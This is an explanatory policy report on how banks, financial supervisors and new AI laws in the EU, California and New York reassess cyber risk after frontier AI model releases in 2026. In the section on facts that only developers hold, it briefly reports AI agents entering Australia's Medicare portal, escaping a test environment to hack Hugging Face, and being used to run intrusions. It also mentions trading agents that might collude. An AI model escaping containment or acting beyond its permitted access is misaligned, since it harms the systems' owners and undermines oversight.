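Directors who aren't engineers can still test the report. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests questions for leaders, including how the organisation gets assurance about its suppliers' systems and what its last exercise found. At this bank on 22 December, the answers are that it has no good evidence about the mobile app and that it failed the exercise. Minutes that record both answers and the money the board approved in response are better evidence of a real reassessment than minutes in which the board "noted" a red entry in the register.

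### Choose what will prompt the next review

The last job is to decide in advance what will reopen the assessment. "A significant development in AI" is useless, because the bank would have to argue about it each time. The bank picks events that an analyst can check with a yes or no:

- AISI, or another public tester, reports that an open-weight model has taken over Zero Energy.
- A model takes over a test network that has defenders actively trying to stop it.
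- The number of findings open for more than seven days rises three weeks in a row after the contractors start.

If none of these happens by 15 March, the bank reviews the assessment on that date. When AISI tests Monday's model, an analyst compares the result with the assumptions in the December assessment. If the assumptions still hold, the analyst writes another half-page note and the bank continues its repairs.

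If the bank had left all this to its annual review on 10 May 2027, it would have started eight weeks after the planning date, with 1,931 serious weaknesses open.

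## Checking whether firms and regulators reacted enough

A supervisor who visits the imaginary bank in January 2027 can quickly judge how it reacted because the bank recorded the dates. An analyst logged the new model on 7 December, the chief information security officer started urgent repairs on 8 December, and the board had a new assessment on 22 December. Suppose a second bank with the same systems did nothing until its annual review on 10 May and happened not to be attacked. It reacted worse than the first bank even though it lost nothing, and the first bank would still have reacted well if a criminal had broken in on 9 December.

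A fair test of under-reaction therefore ignores what happened afterwards. Four questions help to keep hindsight out.

1. What evidence existed? List it with publication dates, and strike out anything that appeared after the decision.
2. When did it reach the firm? For a public announcement, this is normally the same day. For a private alert, it is the day the alert arrived.
3. How many days passed before the firm reassessed?
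4. Did any control change, and when did somebody confirm that the new control worked?

DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper that Dubai's financial regulator wrote with a Cambridge research group, calls the interval that matters most "time to verified exposure reduction". As the name suggests, the measurement should continue after a committee approves a plan and end only when somebody has checked that attackers have less to attack.

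It is better to compare a firm's dates with the date by which people at the time expected the danger to arrive than with its peers' dates. Peer comparison is easy, but a whole industry can be slow. The first bank expected open-weight models to catch up by 15 March 2027. Its assessment took 15 days, which left 83 days for repairs. The second bank would have started 56 days after 15 March. If open-weight models caught up in January instead, the supervisor should still use 15 March, provided the estimate was reasonable when the bank made it.

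GEICO, the car insurer that New York penalised, fails this test even without hindsight. It went at least 258 days without a new risk assessment between the regulator's public letter of 16 February 2021 and the last theft, in November. GEICO had changed one control by repairing its public website, but a reassessment would probably also have looked at the agents' quoting tool, which closely resembled the one already under attack.

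### Counting the days

The same questions apply to regulators. Finance ministries and central banks had an official warning well before Claude Mythos Preview. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, wrote that AI could help attackers search networks and develop exploits faster. Its statement was dated September 2025 and published in Britain on 6 October. The group encouraged the industry to update its risk frameworks but set no guidance or regulatory expectations.

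On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the hackers got into a small number of the targets.

| Date | Event | Days after the G7 statement | Days from the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | Britain publishes the G7 statement | 0 | 183 before |
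| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic reports the AI-run intrusions | 38 | 145 before |
| 20 January 2026 | Treasury Committee criticises UK authorities | 106 | 77 before |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 183 | 0 |
| April 2026 | Canada: OSFI bulletin | At most 206 | At most 23 |
| 30 April 2026 | Australia: APRA letter | 206 | 23 |
| 8 May 2026 | Australia: ASIC letter | 214 | 31 |
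| 15 May 2026 | UK joint statement | 221 | 38 |
| 21 May 2026 | New York: NYDFS letters | 227 | 44 |
| 29 May 2026 | Hong Kong: HKMA circular | 235 | 52 |
| 7 July 2026 | Euro area: ECB letter | 274 | 91 |

The table has no row for the federal agencies that supervise American banks, because their April guidance excluded generative AI and much of what they did next was private.

The median wait between the Mythos announcement and an authority's first letter to firms was 38 days. OpenAI had released a comparable model to the public on day 16, so nearly all of these authorities wrote after the danger they described had spread beyond Anthropic's partners. That is slow for authorities telling banks to repair flaws within days. Counting from Anthropic's November report instead makes the British wait 183 days, but this seems too harsh. The November attackers had succeeded only a few times, which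 justified new test scenarios more than an emergency letter to every firm. The industry group that the Bank of England co-chairs had published two such scenarios, involving AI-equipped attackers, in a document dated October 2025.

Counting the days to the first formal statement also leaves out what regulators did in private. By 17 April the Bank was testing AI risks to the financial system, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), and its governor, Andrew Bailey, had said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Bank and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, and that three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve,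 were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Large banks therefore heard from their supervisors in ways the table leaves out. A small insurance broker probably didn't, so the table is a better guide to what such a firm heard.

The ECB was the slowest in the table, but it asked for the most. Its banks had until 31 October, 207 days after the Mythos announcement, to submit their plans. On AISI's July estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. The plans were therefore due near the end of that range, and most of the work in them could not have been finished by then.

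Some of that criticism depends on hindsight. If Claudia Buch, who signed the ECB's letter, had assumed the lag of six to ten months that held for most of 2025, she would have expected open models to catch up between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027. On that assumption, the 31 October deadline was tight but defensible, and she had also told banks to assess the threat "without delay". The fourth question can't be answered from the plans, because they list controls that banks intend to change.

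### "Wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, had accused the British authorities of under-reacting before any of this. It opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025 and reported on 20 January 2026. It concluded that the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury were not doing enough, and that their "wait-and-see approach" exposed the public and the financial system to harm, according to HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists its three recommendations:

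- The FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers.
- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed around AI.
- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let the financial regulators oversee the services that those companies sell to the industry.

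A select committee can't impose any of this, but the authorities have to respond. Parliament published their replies on 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement, although the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, had signed hers on 1 April. All three rejected the description (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). The Treasury said it wanted safe adoption, not adoption at any cost, and disputed that the framework was ineffective. The FCA replied that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already covered AI, and pointed to the schemes in which firms test AI products under its oversight.

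Breeden gave the longest defence, listing a discussion paper from 2022, roundtables with banks and insurers, a consortium of firms and officials, a survey every two years, and joint work with AISI on the risks from AI agents. She agreed that stress tests were valuable. The Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and was "working to incorporate AI scenarios" into its cyber and operational tests. It was also studying with foreign partners whether AI trading agents might all sell at once. She gave no date for the kind of stress test the committee wanted.

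Most of the items on that list are ways to gather information. Breeden could fairly say that the Bank was watching closely, and she promised to act "when justified", but a critic could call the same policy "wait and see". The letter contains little evidence on the fourth question, whether any bank changed a control as a result. It is also mostly about firms' own use of AI. She had a good case for patience there, because the Bank's evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the system.

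The committee deserves only limited credit for foresight, though. It had warned about cyber weaknesses, but much of its evidence concerned opaque credit decisions, exclusion of poorer customers and fraud. The stress tests it recommended might have exposed slow patching, but neither of its other recommendations would have made a bank patch faster.

The authorities have since moved at different speeds, and the FCA has taken the most visible action. Besides the Mills Review, it published examples of good and poor practice in October in *AI in financial services* (2026) and updated them on 1 December. On 24 November it set out what it expects of firms that deploy AI agents, and of technology providers and social media platforms, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Examples of good practice are useful, but they are looser than the comprehensive guidance the committee requested.

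The Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to autonomous AI in November, warning that agents in different firms could amplify volatility and drain liquidity if they responded to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The same month, the Bank and the FCA published practices for dealing with AI-enabled cyber attacks, telling firms that the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack is shrinking. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes the practices as non-binding and separate from the regulators' consultation on cyber rules.

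The Treasury told the committee that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first designation decisions in 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said in April that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia". In July the government published its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, which is mainly about increasing the use of AI in finance.

### What firms reported

The Bank and the FCA ran their fourth joint survey of AI in finance in July 2026 and published the results on 26 October. The survey closed on 31 July, and the regulators encouraged all firms to complete it (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 of them completed the full version, which included the detailed questions on agents.

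Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most limited what the agents could do on their own. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within predefined rules at 46%, and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and finish tasks with little human involvement. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive jobs such as making payments or executing trades. This fits the evidence Breeden cited in April, although she had also warned that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly, as firms adopted more advanced AI.

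The supplier figures are less reassuring. Outside companies supplied 39% of firms' reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share rose from 35% to 53%, so suppliers may now be able to alter more than half of them. Thirty-four percent of firms named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI, which suggests that many would struggle to notice a supplier's change, let alone assess it.

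The result most relevant to the duty to reassess got less attention. Of the 105 firms, 94% had a firmwide policy or standard on AI, but only around half reported periodic reviews of their systems, and a similar share reported ongoing monitoring. At least 40 or so firms therefore had a policy but reported no periodic reviews.

About 57% of respondents from the firms rated the current risk of AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating to the risk over the next one to three years.

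The FCA separately asked firms how they were using and preparing for frontier models in cyber security, and published what it heard by 2 September, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The main finding in the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* is that firms now discover weaknesses faster than they can respond to them. Experts discard a substantial proportion of what the models report, but the genuine weaknesses that remain can still overload the people who test and install repairs. Several firms called frontier AI a stress test of their existing defences. Some had begun to rank weaknesses by how an attacker could combine them, as well as by their individual ratings.

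This is evidence that the firms under-reacted. They had noticed the change, and some had bought the tools, but their capacity to repair had not kept up. They were stuck at the fourth of the five steps from noticing a change to checking the result.

### What surveys and reviews can show

A survey can show how common something is and whether it is spreading, but its results depend on who answers. The firms that completed the full version may well have larger AI teams than the others. If none of the other 91 firms had deployed agents, the true share with agents among all 196 would be 43%, and if all of them had, it would be 89%. The share of firms using any kind of AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the regulators cautioned that the two surveys differ in scope and respondents. The answers are also unchecked, and a firm has little reason to tell its supervisor that nobody follows its AI policy.

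Surveys are also slow. The answers were 87 days old when published, and the survey runs every two years. If the length of cyber task that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated, it will double about five times between surveys.

A supervisory review can go deeper, because a supervisor can ask for documents and compare them with what staff say. The FCA's published findings only summarise what firms told it, without giving the number of firms or how long any of them took to repair a flaw. The FCA stated that the findings set no new rules, guidance or expectations. It presumably knows more than it published, but the published findings don't show whether firms were closer to keeping up in August than in May.

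Neither exercise collected the dates that the four questions need, though collecting them would take little work. A supervisor could choose one event, such as the Mythos announcement, and ask each bank when it logged the event, judged whether it was material, finished reassessing, first changed a control and tested that control. The supervisor could learn a good deal from missing dates, and from a group of banks that all reassessed in the week after the supervisor's letter. To catch invented dates, the supervisor could check a sample against minutes and automatic IT logs.

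Outside evidence is also useful, because regulators are poorly placed to judge themselves. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026), published on 3 December, reported calls for the European authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The first call implies that regulators had done too little, and it came 240 days after the Mythos announcement. It also fits poorly with the ECB's approach of collecting and comparing plans, which is thorough but takes months. The second call concerns delays that banks can't fix, because they must wait for the supplier to write the patch.

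### Reacting too much

Firms and regulators can also do too much. The imaginary bank's reassessment took 15 days. If the bank had run one for each of the five frontier releases between April and June 2026, it would have spent 75 of 84 days reassessing, mostly using the same people responsible for repairs.

Hurried repairs also cause problems. In its review, the FCA advised firms to find out whether they could speed up "without creating operational instability", and to separate observed risks from speculative ones. A bank that rushes out a patch for every flaw a model reports will interrupt services to fix some flaws that no attacker could use. Because customers notice those interruptions but nobody sees the break-ins that patches prevent, most banks are probably pushed towards doing too little until a competitor is breached and the board wants everything patched within days.

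Repeated warnings have a drawback too. Between May and early December 2026, a British bank could have read at least seven official or semi-official messages about AI and cyber attacks. The NCSC wrote in May and December, the three authorities in May, the industry group in June, the FCA around the start of September, and the Bank and the FCA together in November. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 31 August Andrew Bailey, in his other role as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20 governments, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system.

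The May statement, the FCA's review and the November practices were each reasonable when they came out, but none imposed new obligations. A compliance officer who has set aside two such documents without acting on them, and faced no consequences, will probably do the same with the next one. A regulator can make a warning harder to ignore by stating what has changed since the last one, which assumption in a typical risk assessment no longer holds, and when it will ask firms what they did. If nothing has changed, it should probably not send the warning.

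A firm can check its threshold for reassessing by counting how many of its recent reassessments changed a control. If all of them did, it is probably missing smaller changes that also deserved attention. If none of the last five did, it may be reassessing too readily or just putting new dates on an old document. The supervisor can tell which by choosing one assumption from the latest assessment, such as how long an attacker needs to exploit a flaw, and asking for the evidence behind it.

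## What sector regulators cannot reach

Even if every bank, hospital, utility and carrier noticed each important model, reassessed the right assumptions and finished its repairs on time, frontier AI would still expose them to risks that reassessment can't remove. Developers decide when to release a model and hold many of the facts about it. A foreign government can cut off access to it. Firms that each act sensibly can still fail at the same time, and some of the worst hazards don't belong to any sector.

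### The decision to release a model

The imaginary British bank planned to finish its repairs by 15 March 2027, the earliest date it expected an open-weight model to match GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose a developer publishes such a model on 4 January, the day the bank's contractors start work. The bank still has 491 serious weaknesses open and has lost the ten weeks it had set aside for repairs. The bank's supervisor has no grounds to criticise it and no power over the developer.

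In April 2026, Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, while OpenAI chose to release the comparable GPT-5.5 to the public. Both companies may have judged well, but no bank supervisor could have delayed either release or attached conditions to it.

Developers may build a hacking tool without intending to. In July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, examined the new models in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). It reported that developers had trained them to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it, and inferred that models trained specifically to find flaws could be even more capable. A release that looks like an ordinary product upgrade can therefore change the risk for every bank.

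As chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), Andrew Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter of 28 August 2026 that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, quotes his view that "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis" should be a priority. Bailey also warned that AI "will not respect national borders", so one country's weak defences can become a problem for others.

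The Bank of England, which Bailey runs, had defended its existing rules to Parliament in April. That defence is compatible with his letter, in which he asks governments to deal with something that financial rules don't cover. But the "appropriate steps" he wants them to take could mean anything from voluntary testing to a licence. The FSB has no authority over developers either. In its press release, the FSB (2026) offered to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

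### Facts that only the developer holds

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps card details secret and lets a browser confirm that a bank's website is genuine. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and does not disclose the companies' methods. The companies told the US government before the announcement. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and wrote that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

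Because a bank uses encryption almost everywhere, it can log this announcement and judge it material within minutes. But it cannot then identify which controls the discovery weakens. The flaw might affect its mobile app, its backups, its links to other banks or none of these, and the bank doesn't know what an attack would cost. Outside reports help a little. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

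The companies had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods would have helped criminals. Researchers who find a software flaw also usually tell the maker privately first, and the ESRB notes that the maker often gets up to 90 days to patch a severe one. But a software flaw normally has one maker to tell, whereas thousands of companies may use the same algorithm in their products, so most of them have to wait for the details.

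The bank can still list where it uses each algorithm and move to the post-quantum standards, starting with the data that must stay secret longest. Its supervisor will struggle to judge whether the bank is moving fast enough, because the decisive evidence has not reached the bank.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal shows the same problem after an incident. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent entered the portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, at least 63 days later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Better monitoring might have revealed the intrusion sooner. Without it, the portal's operator had no reason to reassess in July or August.

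Stricter sector rules alone would not have closed that gap. If the portal had belonged to an Australian bank, CPS 234 would have required the bank to notify APRA of a serious incident within 72 hours. But the 72 hours start when the bank becomes aware of it, and CPS 234 sets no deadline for the company whose agent got into the portal.

In July another OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Wealth Professional reports, citing Reuters. The model makers reported several such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Their openness is useful, but outsiders learn of an incident only after the developer has noticed it and chosen when to publish. A supervisor can't check for incidents that a developer missed or kept to itself.

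### Access that a foreign government can end

A bank that reassesses its cyber risk may sensibly decide to search its own code with the most capable model available. The ESRB reports that access to such models went mainly to American institutions at first, then to a few other countries, and later to some EU institutions, though not in every member state. Anthropic then suspended its latest models for all customers, including its American partners, citing the need to comply with US export controls that restricted the models to US nationals. The ESRB described Project Glasswing as effectively halted.

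Wealth Professional wrote that the nationality restriction applied "at one point", which implies it was temporary. But a bank that lost access to the model halfway through a review would have had a list of weaknesses and no way to test its repairs with the same tool, while criminals using other models were unaffected.

DORA already requires a bank to have an exit strategy for technology services that support its critical functions. This strategy works best when the bank can switch to a similar supplier that the same order doesn't affect. The ESRB counts only one leading AI provider headquartered in the EU, the French company Mistral, and warns that European institutions can't assume early access to future models. It also notes that governments already restrict exports of advanced chips and once did the same with encryption. The ESRB can't know whether Washington will impose another block,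 but risk officers should plan for one because it has already happened once.

APRA treats this kind of dependence as a risk that its supervisors should examine. Its operational risk standard, CPS 230, has since July 2025 required firms to assess the risks of relying on a material supplier, including location and concentration risks, before entering an arrangement with it. The firm's policy must also cover how it would replace the supplier or exit the arrangement. An Australian bank that relies on one American developer faces both location and concentration risks, and APRA can ask what the bank would do if it suddenly lost access to the model. But APRA cannot make the US government give notice or exempt Australian banks.

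A bank can reduce the damage by keeping its findings outside the supplier's system and testing a second model in advance. It can also download an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so the bank would be defending itself with a weaker tool than it had planned to use.

### Sensible firms that fail together

Suppose ten banks each keep their payment services running on 99 days out of 100. If their outages are independent, five or more will be down on the same day about once in 113,000 years. If all the outages come from one piece of software the banks share, all ten will be down together three or four times a year. Each bank's record is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examines the banks one at a time can't tell the difference.

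The ESRB's main concern is this kind of shared exposure. It concluded that mitigation by individual institutions is unlikely to be enough when a flaw affects a critical supplier, a widely shared technology or an open source component. DORA requires banks to keep registers of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these may miss dependencies further down the supply chain. A bank may know which company runs its payments software without knowing which open source library that company uses.

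Patching can also expose many banks at once. When a software maker releases a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and the ESRB reports that current models can turn the flaw into a working attack within hours. If 40 careful banks each spend a day testing the patch before installing it, attackers have 40 exposed targets that day. A bank that skips the tests risks causing its own outage. A better answer needs cooperation. For example, the banks could agree on shared tests and divide the work, which would get all of them patched sooner.

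The ESRB acknowledges that there are few data on how these models perform in real attacks, and it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios of spreading disruption. It expects defenders to gain more than attackers over a longer period, as they have from earlier technologies. Its warning applies to the next few years, when many banks still have old systems and attackers can adopt new models faster than banks can.

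AI agents could also fail together. In its November assessment, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each works as intended, according to Business Quarter. FCA-commissioned research suggests that around a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026). Suppose a fifth of a bank's savers, holding £1 billion of its £5 billion in instant-access accounts, tell their agents to find the best interest rate. If a rival raises its rate one morning, £1 billion could leave by lunchtime, with every agent doing what its owner asked. Even a perfect reassessment of the bank's own systems might not prevent this, because the speed comes from its customers' software.

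*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents could collude and make markets more volatile. The committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. To study the risk before it grows, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, in which agents act as portfolio managers in simulated markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

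Central banks can help close this gap because monitoring the whole financial system is part of their job. They can run exercises with many banks at once and collect the same data from all of them. They have less power over the company that supplies the agents to savers. A rule that makes each bank reassess its own risk will not show any of them what the other banks' customers are about to do.

### Hazards that belong to no sector

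Anthropic added stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It did so under its own safety policy. Developers have since released far more capable models.

No sector regulator has the job of deciding whether such safeguards are good enough. Financial regulators supervise banks, and the FDA's device rules don't cover a general chatbot, even one that explains how to grow a virus. Biosecurity law comes closest, but it mostly covers laboratories. In the United States, a laboratory that holds the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and review its security plan every year and after any incident (42 CFR 73.11). That duty to reassess is sensible, but it doesn't apply to a person who asks a chatbot for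 help and works in a rented room. That person may be committing a serious crime, which the police can investigate, but no supervised firm is involved that could be required to reassess the risk.

Regulated organisations can still reduce the harm. A hospital can plan for an outbreak, and a company that sells made-to-order DNA can check its customers and refuse suspicious orders. These measures are worthwhile, but each deals with only one stage of an attack. The developer can act earlier by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking dangerous answers and watching for suspicious users. This is probably cheaper than preparing every hospital for an outbreak. The decision to publish open weights matters so much here because it ends the developer's control over users and safeguards.

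### Can the perimeter be stretched?

Defenders of the present system can fairly answer some of these objections by pointing out that the regulatory perimeter is set by statute, so Parliament can move it. Parliament did so in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which created the critical third parties regime. This regime lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms at once. Once the Treasury has designated a supplier, the regulators can gather information from it, assess its resilience and make rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

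The regime's first designations took about three years. Oversight of four cloud providers, owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, began on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The EU had designated 19 technology firms a year earlier (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026). The nine British designations do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. In July the Treasury Committee said that the government may need to consider designating specific AI firms as their use in finance expands (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*, 2026).

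Designating an AI developer would help with some gaps. If many banks ran their fraud checks on one developer's model, regulators could require the developer to manage the risk of an outage and to keep them and the banks informed during a major incident. But oversight covers only the resilience of the services that a designated company provides to the financial sector, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Google and Amazon develop AI models as well as running clouds, and the designation of their cloud companies gives the Bank of England no power over when either group releases its next model. The regime also does not cover a developer whose model affects a bank only through criminals' use of it, because that developer provides no service to the bank.

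The FCA has instead pointed out how far its existing perimeter already extends. In its position on agentic AI, published on 24 November 2026, it warned companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Whether they need it depends on what the agent does. An agent that explains how mortgages work may need no licence, while one that moves money, arranges a loan or gives investment advice may put its provider inside the perimeter. Regulated firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others, and the FCA will keep assessing agentic services as they change (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

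The FCA's focus on what an agent does now suits software that changes every month, because an update can bring a product inside the regulatory perimeter. An authorised provider must also tell the FCA anything about its business that the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which would reduce the information gap for agents that handle money.

Sector regulation still depends on companies coming forward. Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* that in November four British regulators, including the FCA, complained in an open letter that firms launching personal AI agents had not been "consistently early or open" with them. The FCA acknowledges that a model's use of personal context can make it harder to decide whether an activity needs a licence. The Financial Policy Committee listed liability and compensation for agents' bad transactions among its unresolved questions.

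| Gap | If the Treasury designated an AI developer | If the FCA authorised an agent provider |
|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | No control over releases | Covers the financial service, not the underlying model |
| Facts held by developers | Information about services to finance | Information about the authorised business |
| Loss of access from abroad | Plans for disruption, but no power over an export order | Plans for disruption, but no power over an export order |
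| Firms failing together | The regime's main purpose, for shared suppliers | Some control over agents that pay or trade |
| Biological weapons | None | None |

Extending the regulatory perimeter therefore works best where the AI company is in effect doing financial business or supplying firms that do. Parliament could go further and give the FCA power over model releases, since a release can raise the risk to every bank. The FCA would then have to decide whether a model that also designs proteins and helps with homework is safe to release, based mainly on how it might affect banks. The health and energy regulators would have an equally good claim to a veto. A developer could face several regulators applying different tests to the same model, and a model that posed no special danger to any one sector could pass them all and still help somebody make a weapon.

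## Deciding when dedicated AI rules are needed

Legislators can write one law for the companies that build the models and so avoid a series of vetoes from different sectors. The EU, California and New York have each passed such a law. The US federal government considered compulsory checks before release in the spring of 2026 but chose voluntary cooperation instead. Dedicated AI rules apply to developers, whom bank and hospital supervisors mostly can't reach. But they also rely on somebody noticing a change and updating a document, so they can fail in the same way as the older rules.

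### What each set of rules requires, and when

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk large enough to harm the public across the EU. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives few details on how to do this. Legislators left them to a Code of Practice that developers can choose to sign, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

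A developer that signs the Code writes a framework explaining how it manages risk in general and a report on each model explaining why that model's risks are acceptable. It must assess the framework at least every 12 months and send each update, with a changelog, to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) within five business days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). It must update a model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model and a serious incident involving a similar model. A serious incident at one developer can therefore oblige another to update its report. The Code clearly covers changes outside the firm, whereas New York's cyber rule for banks leaves room to argue about whether they count.

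The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

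California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

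A developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This clause applies only when the developer edits its own document. If users discover in March that a model released in January can take over company networks, the clause doesn't require the developer to update its framework, and the yearly review may be months away. A bank rule with the same kind of trigger wouldn't require a new risk assessment when the bank's risks changed.

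New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same kind of developer. Developers must register by that date with an office inside NYDFS, the state's financial regulator, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November, and developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). NYDFS told banks in May to update their risk assessments because of frontier models, and it will soon hear from the companies that make those models. CSIS found that laws of this kind generally require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

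The release of Claude Mythos Preview led the White House to study an order that would have required developers to prove certain models safe before releasing them. CSIS reports that the order the White House issued in June set up only a voluntary framework, in which companies can give the government early access to a model. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release. Neither California nor New York can demand such testing. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme, and the scheme can't require it to update anything when a model changes. The administration has also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the California and New York rules may not survive in their present form.

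| | Who is covered | What prompts an update | Largest fine | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code | Models over 10^25 operations, or ones the Commission designates | Framework: 12 months at most. Model report: when the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August |
| California: SB 53 | Developers over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Framework: yearly review, and 30 days to publish a material modification. New report for a new or substantially modified model | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
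| New York: RAISE Act | As in California | Framework: periodic review | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US federal order | Developers that volunteer | Nothing | None | Voluntary since June |

A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could owe $300 million for a breach in the EU but at most $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. For a company of that size, New York's power to demand registration and prompt reports probably matters more than its fines.

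### What these rules add

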